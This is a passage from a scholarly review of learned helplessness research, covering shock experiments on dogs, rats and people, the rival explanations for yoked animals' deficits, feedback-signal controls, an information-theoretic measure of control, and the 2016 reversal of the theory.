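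Maier and Seligman also objected that Bracewell and Black had used a single-crossing test, on which other laboratories usually found no effect of inescapable shock in rats. Bracewell and Black may have found an effect because they left out the warning signal. In most shuttle-box experiments, a tone or light stops when the animal crosses, which makes it easier to notice that crossing works.

Hymie Anisman and Gary Waller (1973) proposed that freezing becomes a rat's dominant reaction to shock when it has no effective response. They pointed out that stronger shock makes rats freeze more and avoid later shock less well, while scopolamine, a drug that reduces freezing, improves avoidance. Maier and Seligman replied that these experiments concerned avoiding a shock before it began, whereas their own animals failed to escape one that was already hurting them. They also asked why inescapable shock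 should cause more freezing than escapable shock unless the rat had learned that it was inescapable. One plausible answer is that a rat that can stop the shock by turning a wheel learns to do so, and turning the wheel may take the place of freezing.

Maier (1970) tested stillness more directly, by training dogs to keep still. He put panels a quarter of an inch above a dog's head and on each side of it. Once a shock began, the dog could end it only by going a set time without touching a panel. Shock makes a restrained dog jerk its head, so the dog had to suppress this movement. Yoked dogs received the same shocks but could not end them, and a third group received none.

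All three groups then had 12 days of testing in a shuttle box. The dogs that had learned to hold still were slow to start jumping, so the habit did interfere. But they all eventually learned, while half of the yoked dogs never did. If stillness fully explained the yoked dogs' failure, the dogs trained to hold still should have done at least as badly.

A critic could reply that the yoked dogs had learned a more persistent habit of staying still. Animals often persist longer with a response that has worked only occasionally than with one that has worked every time, and a yoked dog's shocks would sometimes have ended by chance while it was motionless. Maier and Seligman conceded that inescapable shock might establish a stronger habit than Maier's training had, but thought their critics now had to demonstrate this.

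In an unpublished experiment by Maier and Rhoades, learning to end shock with a wheel gave rats some protection against later inescapable shock. Unlike the dogs that Seligman and Maier protected, these rats had not practised the test response, which makes a simple habit of stillness a less likely explanation. The experiment does not rule it out, because the rats had learned to be active during shock and might have been slower to become still in the restraining tube.

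Burdette, Krantz and Amsel (1975), in *Effects of inescapable shock in the rat*, tried to cure the deficit by letting rats run along a straight alley after the inescapable shocks and before the escape test, hoping to replace whatever response was getting in the way. The rats did better afterwards, which gave some support to the theory of competing responses. However, the results from a control group that had received only the earlier shock led Burdette and colleagues to consider other explanations.

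### Cold water and a shortage of noradrenaline

Besides stomach damage, Weiss measured rats' brain levels of noradrenaline, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another and that plays a part in movement. Levels were lower after inescapable shock than after the same amount of escapable shock. In 1975 Weiss, Glazer and Pohorecky proposed that this shortage, rather than anything the animals had learned, explained the original dog experiments. On this theory, a dog short of noradrenaline could still move, but not enough to discover how to get over a high barrier. The theory also explained why the dogs recovered within two days, since the brain replaces the missing noradrenaline.

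To test the theory, Weiss and colleagues needed to lower noradrenaline without teaching the rats that their responses were useless, so they used cold water. Some rats swam for a few minutes at 2°C, which rapidly lowers noradrenaline, and others at 28°C, which does not. The researchers reasoned that both groups had equally little control. Half an hour later, the cold-water rats were very slow to learn a single crossing of a shuttle box, while the warm-water rats learned normally. Earlier practice in the shuttle box reduced the deficit. The deficit was gone after 48 hours, except in rats that had already done badly in an earlier test. The dogs had shown much the same pattern.

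Weiss and colleagues then varied the effort needed to escape. Rats that had swum in cold water did worse when the barrier was higher. But they learned normally when they sat in a tube and only had to poke their noses through a hole to escape. Rats given a session of strong inescapable shock also learned the nose-poke task normally, although the same session impaired barrier crossing.

Their boldest prediction from the noradrenaline theory was that the harm would disappear with repeated exposure, because the brain adapts to repeated stress. If animals were instead learning helplessness, 14 sessions of inescapable shock should do at least as much harm as one. After 14 sessions of cold water or strong shock, rats learned to cross normally. Weiss et al. also found that repeated shock no longer lowered noradrenaline, and that tyrosine hydroxylase, the brain enzyme that controls how fast the body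 makes noradrenaline, had become more active.

Drugs gave similar results. Tetrabenazine, which depletes noradrenaline and related chemicals, made rats worse at crossing. Pargyline, which slows the breakdown of these chemicals, prevented inescapable shock from having the same effect.

### Milder shocks and a day's wait

Maier and Seligman accepted that Weiss and colleagues had probably explained their own results correctly. Rats came out of the cold water limp, and half an hour later they had great difficulty moving and some trouble righting themselves. But Maier and Seligman disputed that an ordinary helplessness experiment leaves animals in anything like this condition.

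| Experiments on rats | Strength of shock | Length of session | Delay before the test or measurement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual helplessness experiments | 1 mA | 1 to 1.5 hours | Usually 24 hours |
| Weiss's tests of escape after strong shock | 4 mA | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Weiss's shorter study of noradrenaline | 3 mA | 3 hours | 20 or 40 minutes |
| Weiss's longer studies of noradrenaline | 3.4 mA where known | 20 to 24 hours | 2 minutes or less |

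In the three-hour study, noradrenaline was not reliably lower in the yoked rats than in unshocked rats. The yoked and controlling rats differed because the controlling rats had more than usual. For the theory to explain a helplessness experiment, a much milder session would have to cause a shortage that lasts until the next day, and Maier and Seligman argued that no one had found such a shortage. Weiss had also found the drop only in rats that lived in groups before the experiment, but inescapable shock interfered with escape whether rats had lived in groups or alone.

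Jackson and Maier repeated the cold swim, and the rats they tested 24 hours later crossed normally. In another experiment, 64 shocks of 1 milliampere did not impair rats on a test requiring one crossing, even half an hour later, so mild shock evidently does not leave rats too weak to run. Two experiments on repeated exposure were also evidence against Weiss's account. After 15 daily sessions of mild inescapable shock, rats still failed the test requiring three lever presses. After ten sessions, yoked rats failed to learn a test requiring two crossings, while unshocked rats and rats that had controlled the shock learned it.

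Another drawback of cold water as a test of the theory is that it can dull pain. Bodnar, Glusman and colleagues (1979) tested rats 30 minutes after 3.5-minute swims, the same delay and one of the two swimming times that Weiss had used, and found that severe cold made them less sensitive to pain. Some of Weiss's rats may have been slow to escape because the shock hurt less. This can't be the whole explanation, because rats did learn to escape by poking their noses through a hole after swimming in cold water.

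Maier and Seligman marked much of the evidence for their reply as unpublished. This includes the cold-water and mild-shock experiments by Jackson and Maier, both experiments on repeated exposure, and the wheel-turning experiment by Maier and Rhoades. It also includes Abramson and Seligman's finding that forcing rats to make the escape response cured their deficit even when a drug had lowered their noradrenaline. The experiment with bursts of noise was a conference paper. All of this work came from Maier and Seligman's own laboratories. Maier's experiment on stillness and the two by Maier and Testa had appeared in journals, but these were also Maier's own work. Kelsey independently supported the case that hidden connections matter. The case against adaptation to repeated shock rested on the two unpublished experiments on repeated exposure, which used milder shock than Weiss had. Strong shock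 might exhaust rats in a way that fades with repetition, while mild shock harms them in some other way that does not fade.

### Stillness rewarded by the end of shock

Howard Glazer and Weiss (1976) also found a deficit that lasted at least a week, longer than a noradrenaline shortage should last. They attributed it to what they called learned inactivity. Rats struggle when a shock begins but often stop after three or four seconds. If the shock always lasts five seconds, it ends soon after the rat becomes still, and the relief rewards the stillness. Consistent with this, Glazer and Weiss found the lasting deficit only when the inescapable shocks lasted at least five seconds.

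They also returned to the nose-poke, which suits a rat that has learned not to run about. Rats that had earlier received inescapable shock learned it faster than rats that had received escapable shock or none. This is the best evidence for learned inactivity, because the theory predicted an advantage and not just the absence of a deficit. Maier and Seligman had suggested that the response's effect was easy to notice in Weiss's earlier nose-poke test because a warning signal stopped when the rat responded. That might explain why yoked rats did no worse than the others, but not why they would do better.

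Kelsey's results do not fit well with the timing that the stillness explanation requires. In the half of the yoked group that received the least shock, shocks averaged only 2.9 seconds, so most should have ended while the rats were still struggling. Yet these rats did as badly in the test as the yoked rats that received more shock. In another experiment, Kelsey locked the wheels during inescapable shock. Rats that could not turn a wheel should have been more likely to become still, but they escaped on 20.2 of 25 trials, compared with 13.6 for rats whose wheels turned freely. Kelsey suggested that the rats with free wheels had learned that a voluntary action was useless and that this learning carried over to running. However, the two groups did not differ reliably in speed, so the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest.

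*The nature of the initial coping response and the learned helplessness effect* (Maier and Jackson, 1977) describes a more exact test, in which rats could end a shock by turning a wheel. The start of a shock often made a rat jerk the wheel in less than 0.8 seconds. This reflex ended the shock for one group of eight rats, while for another eight only a turn completed after 0.8 seconds counted. Each of these rats had a yoked partner, and eight more rats sat in the apparatus without shock.

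The rats that could end the shock by reflex had control over it, but they did as badly as the yoked rats in the two-crossing test. Five of the eight failed to learn, as did five in each yoked group. Only one rat failed in the group that had to respond later, and only one in the unshocked group. Learned inactivity does not explain this result well, because about three quarters of the shocks in the reflex group ended within 0.8 seconds, immediately after the rat had moved. Only about 2% lasted between five and ten seconds, when their ending might have rewarded stillness.

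Maier and Jackson suggested that the rats did not realize that their reflex had ended the shock. In experiments by Turner and Solomon in 1962, human volunteers who ended a shock by reflexively moving a big toe thought that the experimenter was deciding when it stopped. If rats are similar, control protects an animal only when the animal can discover that it has control.

The two controlling groups may also have differed because the rats that had to wait got useful practice. On 61% of trials, they turned the wheel too soon and then had to turn it again. The two-crossing test requires the same persistence after a first response fails. The experiment still helps with Church's objection that the yoke can give sensitive animals too much shock. All the rats yoked to the reflex group had received less shock than any rat that had to respond later, but they did worse.

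Rosellini and DeCola (1981), in *Inescapable shock interferes with the acquisition of a low-activity response*, used the nose-poke with no shock in the test. Hungry rats had to poke their noses into a hole while a light was on to get food. Over six daily sessions, yoked rats were slower to respond than controlling and unshocked rats, which did not differ from each other. The yoked rats tended to move less while the light was on, but not between trials. If they had become generally inactive, they would be expected to move less between trials too. Rosellini and DeCola thought the yoked rats moved less during the light because they had not yet learned how to get food.

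This is hard to explain as a habit of keeping still, but it is compatible with the advantage that Glazer and Weiss found. During shock, yoked rats may be both slower to learn what works and more likely to keep still. If the correct response is a small movement, keeping still may help them more than slower learning hurts them.

### Several effects of the same shock

Maier's later results made a single explanation harder to defend. In 1976, he and Seligman had cited the deficit's apparent permanence in rats as evidence that a temporary shortage of noradrenaline didn't cause it. Three years later, Maier and colleagues found that the deficit was gone within 48 hours. A day after inescapable shock, the rats were also less sensitive to pain and moved less in the shuttle box, even when they had nothing to learn. Both changes faded over the same two days. Lack of control was at least partly responsible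 for the reduced movement.

Kelsey found a deficit after 70 hours, but those rats had received about 21 minutes of shock over six hours. The usual session of 64 to 80 five-second shocks delivers less than seven minutes of shock. The amount of shock may affect how long the deficit lasts, and perhaps also how much of it comes from reduced movement.

In their 1979 chapter "Learned helplessness: All of us were right (and wrong)", Maier and Jackson argued that reduced sensitivity to pain might explain why the rats moved less. The next year Seligman, Weiss and colleagues (1980), in *Coping behavior*, devoted more than 50 pages to learned helplessness, physiological change and learned inactivity. By then the evidence no longer supported the view that only one of these explanations could be true. Weiss's strong shocks and cold water weakened rats, and Glazer and Weiss had good evidence for learned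 inactivity in some tests. But neither finding explains why yoked rats should do worse when relief comes a second late, or when food is the reward.

### Choosing instead of running

A task in which the right and wrong responses need the same amount of movement can separate learning from activity more cleanly. A sluggish animal will respond slowly, but it should choose correctly as often as any other. The experimenter can record errors separately from response times.

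*Immunization and helplessness phenomena in the rat in a nonaversive situation* (1977) describes an experiment of this kind without any shock. Rats that had first faced an insoluble problem did worse on a visual discrimination task, which was arranged so that an incompatible response could not be the cause. Solving a soluble problem first reduced the harm. Inescapable noise had a similar effect on students solving anagrams whose letters always came in the same order. According to Maier and Seligman, students without depression needed 6.9 correct solutions in a row to notice the order after inescapable noise, compared with 4.5 after escapable noise and 3.7 after none. Weakness or a habit of sitting still is unlikely to explain this delay.

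A choice test with dogs gave a less favourable result for the theory. In *On unpredictability as a causal factor in "learned helplessness"*, Overmier and Wielkiewicz (1983) had dogs use two visual signals to choose how to escape or avoid shock. Dogs that had earlier received only shocks chose as well as dogs that had heard only tones. Dogs that had received random, unrelated tones and shocks did worst. Overmier and Wielkiewicz concluded that these dogs had learned that signals were irrelevant, which is different from learning that their own responses were useless.

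## Separating control over shock from knowing when it will end

A rat that has learned to end shock by turning a wheel can tell from its own movement that the shock is about to stop and that some time in safety will follow. Its yoked partner receives the same shock but has no such cue. The two rats therefore differ in what they can predict as well as in what they can control, and matching the shocks more closely does not separate these differences. In their review of how control affects the brain, Baratta and colleagues include only studies that compare physically identical stressors with and without control. That rule is sensible, but it does not ensure that both animals can tell when the shock will end.

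### A second yoked group

An experimenter can separate prediction from control by adding a fourth group, which is yoked like the second group but gets a light or tone after each shock.

| Group | Can the animal end the shock? | What marks the ending, apart from the shock stopping? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Yes | Its own response |
| Yoked | No | Nothing |
| Yoked with a feedback signal | No | A light or tone |
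| Untreated | No shock | No shock |

If the yoked animals with the signal do as well as the controlling animals, the signal is enough to produce the same benefit on that measure without control. If they do as badly as the ordinary yoked animals, the signal is not a substitute for control. A result in between is harder to interpret, because a light may be a weaker signal than the animal's own movement.

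The timing of the signal matters because a wheel turn comes before the shock ends, while a light that comes on as the shock ends gives the animal no advance notice. The light does provide a distinct stimulus that lasts for part of the safe interval and that the animal can come to associate with safety. But it adds no information about that interval, since the end of the shock marks it equally well.

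A signal that starts shortly before the shock ends more closely imitates the escape response. *Effects of feedback stimulus in fear conditioned with escapable and inescapable shocks* (Ferrandiz and de Vicente, 1995) describes an experiment by Minor, Trauner and colleagues (1990) in which rats received a signal a few seconds before each inescapable shock ended. These rats later behaved like rats that had received no shock.

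### Ulcers, fear and later escape

In Weiss's feedback experiment, the tone followed responses that worked, so the result could not show whether a tone would help a rat with no control. *Safety Signals Can Mimic Responses in Reducing the Ulcerogenic Effects of Shock* (Overmier, Murison, Skoglund and Ursin, 1985) addressed this question and reported that a safety signal could reduce ulceration from shock, as an effective response does. This supports the simpler reading of Weiss's results, that safety itself protects the stomach.

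Mineka, Cook and Miller (1984) asked the same question about fear. Rats usually become more afraid of a place or signal associated with inescapable shock than of one associated with escapable shock. When a short signal followed each inescapable shock, the rats were only about as afraid as rats that could escape.

Volpicelli, Ulm and Altenor (1984) and Jackson and Minor (1988) used the field's original measure, how well animals later learn to escape. Both found that feedback signals during inescapable shock reduced the later difficulty in learning to escape. According to Ferrandiz and de Vicente, rats given the signal in Jackson and Minor's experiments behaved approximately like rats that had been able to escape. Ferrandiz and de Vicente conclude from this literature that the usual difference between the effects of escapable and inescapable shock seems due to feedback and not to control as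 such.

Their own experiment supports that conclusion much more weakly. They first trained rats to escape shock by pressing a lever twice, then randomly assigned the roughly 65% that learned to five groups of five. One group could end each of 80 shocks by pressing. Three groups received 80 inescapable shocks, with a ten-second light after every shock, after a random half of them, or after none. The last group sat in the box without shock. All the rats then returned to the original lever task.

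Rats that had received inescapable shock with no light were the slowest to press, and those with a light after every shock were faster. Rats with a light after only half the shocks did better still, about as well as the rats that could escape. If the light helps by marking safety, marking every safe interval should help more than marking half. Ferrandiz and de Vicente took the result as evidence against the safety explanation.

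There are several reasons to doubt it. Although the paper calls the inescapable groups yoked, their shocks always lasted ten seconds, while the escape group could cut its shocks short. The interval before the next trial began only when the light went off, so the light also gave the rats ten more seconds of rest. The statistical test has 1,995 degrees of freedom for error, which comes from treating 25 rats with 80 trials each as 2,000 separate rats. Trials from the same rat resemble one another, so this greatly exaggerates the evidence. With five rats in a group, one or two unusually quick animals could have produced the advantage of the half-time light.

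### The same signal with less safety after it

A light might also help without marking safety. Maier and Keith (1987) suggested that a stimulus immediately after a shock distracts the animal and interrupts the processing that would otherwise connect the end of the shock with its useless responses, so the animal learns less about its lack of control. The light would then limit the learning that Maier and Seligman thought caused helplessness, rather than reduce fear as the safety account proposes.

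A good way to test whether the light works as a safety signal or a distraction is to keep its timing the same and vary the length of the shock-free period that follows. A distraction should help equally before a long or a short rest, but a safety signal should help less when only a few seconds of rest follow. This is better than giving another yoked group the same lights at random moments, because random signals can have effects of their own. Overmier and Wielkiewicz's dogs did worst after random tones and shocks, apparently because they had learned to ignore signals.

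Two Japanese experiments from 1995 and 1996, summarised in KAKEN, a database of publicly funded research, come close to this test. The researchers compared controlling rats, which could avoid shock in a shuttle box, with two groups of yoked rats, one of which also received a feedback signal. They measured fear by how much the rats' licking was suppressed. In the first experiment, trials were at least 30 seconds apart, and both the controlling rats and the yoked rats with the signal had a lower general level of fear than the ordinary yoked rats. In the second, trials were at least five seconds apart. The controlling rats were still less afraid, but the signal no longer helped.

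The loss of the signal's effect fits the safety account better than the distraction account. More important for the confound, the controlling rats kept their advantage. The same short intervals now followed both their responses and the light, so if responding had helped only by marking a safe interval, these rats should have lost their advantage too. The researchers concluded that control and feedback signals reduce fear in different ways.

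That conclusion needs some care because it rests on a comparison between two experiments. A controlling rat could also predict more than one thing. In an avoidance task, a rat that crosses the box in time can expect no shock on that trial, and a light at the end of a trial doesn't reproduce that expectation. The experiments therefore show that control does more than a feedback signal, but perhaps not that it does more than every kind of prediction.

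Signals that come before a shock can make later escape worse. Bersh, Whitehouse and colleagues reported in 1986 that after nine sessions of inescapable shock, rats' difficulty in escaping became much smaller, unless a signal had preceded the shocks and was also present in the later test. The more reliably the signal had preceded shock, the worse these rats escaped. Its reliability made no difference to rats that had been able to escape the earlier shocks. An experimenter who wants to equalise prediction therefore has to decide whether the animals should be able to predict the start of a shock or its end, because the two can have opposite effects.

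### Is prediction how control works?

One reading of the four-group experiments is that control helps only because it makes shock predictable, and that causing the relief adds nothing. Turning a wheel produces a reliable safety signal, which reduces fear, and less fear leads to fewer ulcers and better learning later. This reading is simple, and it explains why ulcers, fear and later escape all improved when the experimenters provided a signal without control.

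The other reading is that a signal imitates only part of what control does, or produces the same result in a different way. Equal outcomes can't rule this out. Drugan, Ryan and colleagues (1984) found that the tranquilliser Librium also prevented the difficulty in escaping that usually follows inescapable shock. Librium and turning a wheel to stop the shock both interfere somewhere between the shock and the later failure to escape, but that doesn't mean they work in the same way.

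Evidence from the brain favours the second reading. In *The Sensory Insular Cortex Mediates the Stress-Buffering Effects of Safety Signals but Not Behavioral Control* (2008), Christianson and colleagues found that rats without a working sensory insula, a region that combines information from several senses, no longer benefited from safety signals during shock but still benefited from control. If control worked only by producing a safety signal of the same kind as a light, disabling the region should have removed both benefits. The first reading could still be right if the feel of one's own movement also serves as a safety signal but reaches the brain by a different path from a light. But it would then lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

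A feedback signal can provide much of the benefit of control for ulcers, later escape, and general fear when the rests are long. It failed to do so for fear when the rests were short. An ordinary three-group experiment can still show that animals do better when they have control. The experimenter needs the fourth group to claim that control itself is responsible, beyond the predictions that come with it.

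### Control as information

Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, use a definition of control that is related to Maier and Seligman's and keeps control and predictability apart. They ask how much better one can predict the next state of the environment from its present state and the subject's action than from its present state alone:

H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A).

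Here S is the current state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The difference is called transfer entropy.

Suppose a rat that can control its shock has a 50% chance of turning its wheel in each second of the shock, and a turn always ends the shock. A second rat is yoked to the first, so its shock ends at the same moment. A third rat is also yoked to the first, but a light comes on just before the second in which the shock will end.

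| Rat | Uncertainty about the ending, ignoring its action | Uncertainty once its action is known | What the action adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Controlling | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Yoked | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Yoked with a light just before the end | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The third rat can predict perfectly when the shock will end but has no control over it. If the light came on only after the shock had stopped, the rat's figures would be the same as the ordinary yoked rat's.

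Taking the present state into account also avoids mistaking a coincidence for control. Ligneul and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whose forecasts correlate with rain because both depend on earlier weather. Similarly, if a yoked rat always squirms about two seconds into a shock, and its partner usually ends the shock at about three, squirming will seem to end the shock. This apparent control disappears once the state includes how long the shock has been on. The state must include any signals too. If a yoked rat relaxes when it sees the light, relaxing will appear to end the shock unless the experimenter has included the light in the state.

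The idea comes from engineering. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats the controller's setting as the input to a communication channel and the system's next state as the output, so the amount of control is the amount of information transmitted. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) divides this information into a part that does not depend on the present state and a part that does. Suppose a rat has two levers, and a light that is on half the time determines which of them works. A rat that watches the light can end every shock, but each lever works on half the trials, so an experimenter who ignored the light would conclude that the choice of lever made no difference.

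Transfer entropy depends on what the subject does as well as on the apparatus, which is a drawback in triadic experiments. If the controlling rat in the table turned its wheel in 90% of seconds, its action would add only 0.47 bits. If it turned the wheel every second, its action would add zero bits, because the ending would already be certain. A rat that had perfect control and always used it would therefore score the same as a yoked rat. For this reason, Ligneul and colleagues require some exploration, or at least some randomness in the subject's choices. To measure the control that an apparatus offers, an experimenter should vary the actions deliberately rather than rely on an animal that has already learned what to do.

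### People who kept expecting shock

Ligneul and colleagues built a task in which control could change while predictability stayed the same. Participants moved among three shapes by choosing colours. Under some rules, the colour they chose determined the next shape, while under others the current shape determined it, whatever colour they chose. The rules changed without notice, and there were no rewards or punishments. Occasionally, participants had to predict the next shape for each of two colours they might choose. Different answers implied that they thought their choice mattered.

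In the first experiment, with 50 people, the researchers compared two models of how participants decided. The first model learned only what followed each combination of shape and colour. The second also learned what followed each shape regardless of colour, and estimated control from the difference between the two sets of predictions. The second model was right 72.1% of the time about whether people would treat the task as controllable, compared with 66.5% for the first. People seem to keep track of something like transfer entropy, although the second model was only modestly more accurate.

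Another experiment put a yoked shock treatment before this task, with 27 people in each group. The controlling participants learned which of six keys would prevent a mild shock after each cue. The researchers replayed the same sequence of shocks to the yoked participants, whose keys did nothing. Both groups received the same number of shocks, but the yoked participants' expectation of shock stayed high until the end, while their partners' did not. This difference is a direct measure of the prediction confound, because the controlling participants had learned how to prevent the shocks and therefore also knew when none was coming.

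In the shapes task afterwards, the yoked participants needed more evidence before they treated a rule as controllable, by the model's estimate. The difference was large, at 1.1 standard deviations. The yoked participants also gave the same answer for both colours more often, but this more direct evidence was weaker (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test, which would be about 0.09 on a two-sided one). The groups did not differ reliably in accuracy (61% for the yoked group and 65% for the controlling group), so the yoked participants had not simply become worse at the task.

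Ligneul and colleagues take the result as support for the view that uncontrollable stress lowers people's general expectation of control. The later task can test this well because both kinds of rule were predictable. If the yoked participants had only come to see the world as unpredictable, they would have had no particular reason to treat their choices as irrelevant.

But the treatment still mixed control with predictability. The yoked participants had less control over the shocks and also less idea of when they would come, and either could have caused the change. *Sense of control buffers against stress*, a later study of people, lists predictability among the confounds that make control hard to manipulate, along with task difficulty and the chances of reward. A fourth group would separate the two explanations here, as it does with rats. Its members would have keys that do nothing, and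 a cue before each trial showing whether a shock was coming. If they later underestimated their control over the shapes as much as the other yoked participants did, unpredictable shock could not be the reason.

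## Deciding whether lack of control harms or control protects

Even with random assignment, well-matched shocks and a good test, a triadic experiment can fail to show why yoked animals do worse than animals that could control the shock. Lack of control may have harmed the yoked animals, or shock may harm every animal and control may have protected those that had it.

### What each pattern of results supports

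| Result on the test | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the yoked group does badly | The dogs of 1967 | Control made a difference, by harming when absent or protecting when present |
| Both shocked groups do equally badly | Rats' preference for sugar water | Shock does harm, and control makes no difference on this measure |
| The controlling group does badly and the yoked group worse | Job's chicks | Control makes a difference but does not remove all the harm |
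| The controlling group does better than the other two, which are alike | Male rats competing for a warm place | Having control adds a benefit of its own |
| The controlling group does worst | Weiss's rats with punished responses | Using the control has a cost |
| All three groups do equally well | Rats that need to cross a box only once | No effect, or a test too easy to reveal one |

Animals that could control the shock can outperform untreated animals only if the untreated animals have room to improve. Most shuttle-box tests leave little room, because untreated animals soon escape on nearly every trial. An experiment that uses only such a test may therefore miss a benefit of control.

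### Two explanations of the same averages

The first row is the classic result. According to the theory of learned helplessness, the yoked animals learned that responding was useless, while the shock did not impair the controlling animals. The alternative is that prolonged shock makes any animal passive unless it learns that it can end the shock.

The averages from 1967 show why the design can't choose between these. Let s be the number of extra failures that shock causes by itself, u the number that lack of control adds, and c the number that having control prevents. Out of ten trials, the controlling dogs failed 0.38 more often than the untreated dogs, and the yoked dogs 5 more. So

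s − c = 0.38

s + u = 5.

The two averages give two equations, which can't determine the three unknown effects of shock itself, control, and lack of control. If learned helplessness is right, shock by itself causes only 0.38 failures, control prevents none, and lack of control adds 4.62. If passivity is the default, shock by itself causes 5 failures, lack of control adds none, and control prevents 4.62. Any mixture of these two explanations fits just as well. More dogs would make the averages more precise but would not separate the three effects, because every shocked dog either could end the shock or couldn't.

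Baratta and colleagues explain that the original theory focused on what the yoked animals had learned because only they differed from unshocked animals, which was a reasonable approach. If passivity is the default response to shock, control has to cancel almost all the harm that shock does, and that looks like a coincidence. It is less of a coincidence if control stops the process that makes an animal passive than if it adds a separate benefit that happens to be the right size.

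### The reversal of 2016

Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded in *Learned helplessness at fifty* that their original theory "got it backward". They now hold that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive events, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

The evidence comes mainly from male rats. In these rats, prolonged shock activates serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and part of the prefrontal cortex restrains those cells when the rat has control over the shock. Baratta and colleagues report that when experimenters silenced this part of the cortex, rats with control still learned to turn the wheel but later failed to escape, as yoked rats do. They also report that when experimenters activated it during inescapable shock, yoked rats later escaped well. Activating the raphe cells with a drug, without any shock, produced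 the same later failures to escape.

Silencing the cortex nearly creates the group that the ordinary design lacks, shocked animals that have control but get no protection from it. If only the lack of control did harm, these rats should have been fine, since they ended their shocks as efficiently as ever.

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a critique in a Chinese psychology journal, objects that nobody knows whether the prefrontal area receives the same amount of input during escapable and inescapable shock. This is a fair objection to comparing natural activity in the two groups, but it matters less for experiments that changed the activity directly. Those experiments show that prefrontal activity can prevent passivity, but they don't rule out that a yoked rat also learns that its responses are useless and is worse off for it.

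Not everyone has switched to the view that control protects. In *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) still say that repeatedly perceiving a lack of control may produce helplessness.

### Giving control first and taking it away

Adding a second exposure to shock can help distinguish these explanations from behaviour. One group first receives escapable shock, another receives yoked shock, and a third receives none. All three then receive inescapable shock before the test, while a fourth group gets no shock at any stage. If lack of control causes harm and control adds no protection, animals that first received escapable shock should do no better on the test than those that received only inescapable shock. If having control taught them something that restrains passivity, they should do better. The group with earlier yoked shock shows whether any protection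 comes from control or just from earlier exposure to shock.

Earlier control over shock protected the dogs in the 1967 study, and it seems to protect male rats quite broadly. Baratta and colleagues describe an experiment in which escapable shock prevented the usual effects, including poor escape, of defeat by another rat a week later. Different experimenters ran the two stages on different floors, so the rats had few shared cues to connect them. In another experiment, escapable shock at 35 days of age protected rats against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later.

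These results rule out the idea that animals with control over shock learn nothing that matters. But they don't refute learned helplessness, because Seligman and Maier predicted from that theory that control would protect. An animal that already expects to be able to end shock should be slow to learn that it can't.

The duration of the effects is more informative. A standard session of inescapable shock usually impairs escape for two or three days, while the protection lasted eight weeks. If both effects were expectations learned in much the same way, it is hard to see why one would fade so much sooner. The difference is smaller after repeated inescapable shock, which produced longer-lasting failures to escape in dogs.

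The 2021 critique proposes a similar sequence for a different reason, with prolonged escapable stress followed by prolonged inescapable stress. Laboratory rats have probably never had much control over anything, so they may have no expectation of control to lose. Giving them control first would let researchers study how animals become helpless when they lose it. But this order has protected dogs and male rats. A much longer inescapable stage might overcome the protection, but the existing results give little reason to think that losing control is worse than never having had it.

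Some experiments with two shock sessions can't show whether control protects or lack of control harms. In *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns*, Levy, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave rats escapable shock, yoked shock or no shock, then gave them all inescapable shock a week later. After the second session, corticosterone in males averaged 39.9 micrograms per decilitre of blood in the previously yoked rats, 30.7 in those that had had control and 28.3 in those that had stayed in their home cages. Levy and colleagues say that control blocked the increase seen in the yoked rats. It may have, but rats that had had control showed no lower levels than previously unshocked rats, so the result also fits the view that only uncontrollable shock causes the increase. Experimenters could test this by giving another group escapable shock before two sessions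 of inescapable shock and measuring whether its corticosterone still rose at the second.

### When control does more than prevent harm

Results are easier to interpret when animals with control over shock outperform untreated ones. Baratta and colleagues describe a test in which three or four rats on a cold floor compete for one warm place. A week after treatment, male rats that had been able to end their shocks pushed rivals back more often and held the place longer. Yoked and unshocked rats did not differ, so lack of control can't explain the result. Costanza-Chavez (2025) reports in *Controllable stress facilitates increased effort in social and nonsocial tasks* that controllable shock also increases effort in tasks without a rival.

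Practice might explain some of the later advantage of rats that could control the shock. In the standard procedure, the experimenters require more turns of the wheel as a rat gets faster, which rewards persistence. But practice at turning the wheel is not enough to produce the advantage, because silencing the prefrontal cortex removed the advantage without affecting how well the rats turned the wheel.

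The two theories also differ on uncontrollable rewards. The original theory predicted that an animal given food regardless of its behaviour would later be slow to learn how to obtain food. If passivity is instead the default reaction to prolonged unpleasant events, there is no reason to expect this. Rats in the earlier experiment did worse on a discrimination task after an insoluble problem, without any shock. This favours the original theory on this point, unless the insoluble problem was unpleasant enough to explain the result. Even if animals do learn that some of their responses are useless, their passivity after shock could still be an unlearned reaction.

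### Animals that do not fit the average

Two thirds of the roughly 150 dogs given inescapable shock in the 1960s failed to learn to escape, but so did about 5% of dogs that had not been shocked before. If the two groups were otherwise similar, seven or eight of the hundred shocked dogs that failed would have failed anyway. The experimenter can't tell which ones, so the design shows the effect of control on a group, not on any particular dog.

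Neither explanation easily accounts for the one third of dogs that behaved normally after having no control in the harness. If passivity is the default, something must have prevented it in these dogs, and if it comes from learning that responding is useless, something must have prevented that learning. Maier and Seligman suspected in 1976 that the difference lay in the dogs' earlier lives. If so, earlier experience of control could have protected them under either explanation.

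This variation makes small experiments unreliable. Suppose each yoked dog has a two-thirds chance of failing and no controlling dog fails. With eight dogs in each group, at least five yoked dogs must fail for Fisher's exact test to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. About a quarter of such experiments would have too few failures by chance, compared with about 2% of experiments with 12 dogs in each group.

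Mice can vary even more. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites an experiment in which 22% became helpless, regardless of sex. At that rate, a yoked group of eight would contain fewer than two helpless mice on average. Caldarone, George and colleagues found in *Gender differences in learned helplessness behavior are influenced by genetic background* that inescapable shock slowed the later escape of outbred males but not outbred females, although it did slow females of a common inbred strain. These comparisons were with unshocked mice, so they show the effect of inescapable shock as a whole, not the part due to lack of control.

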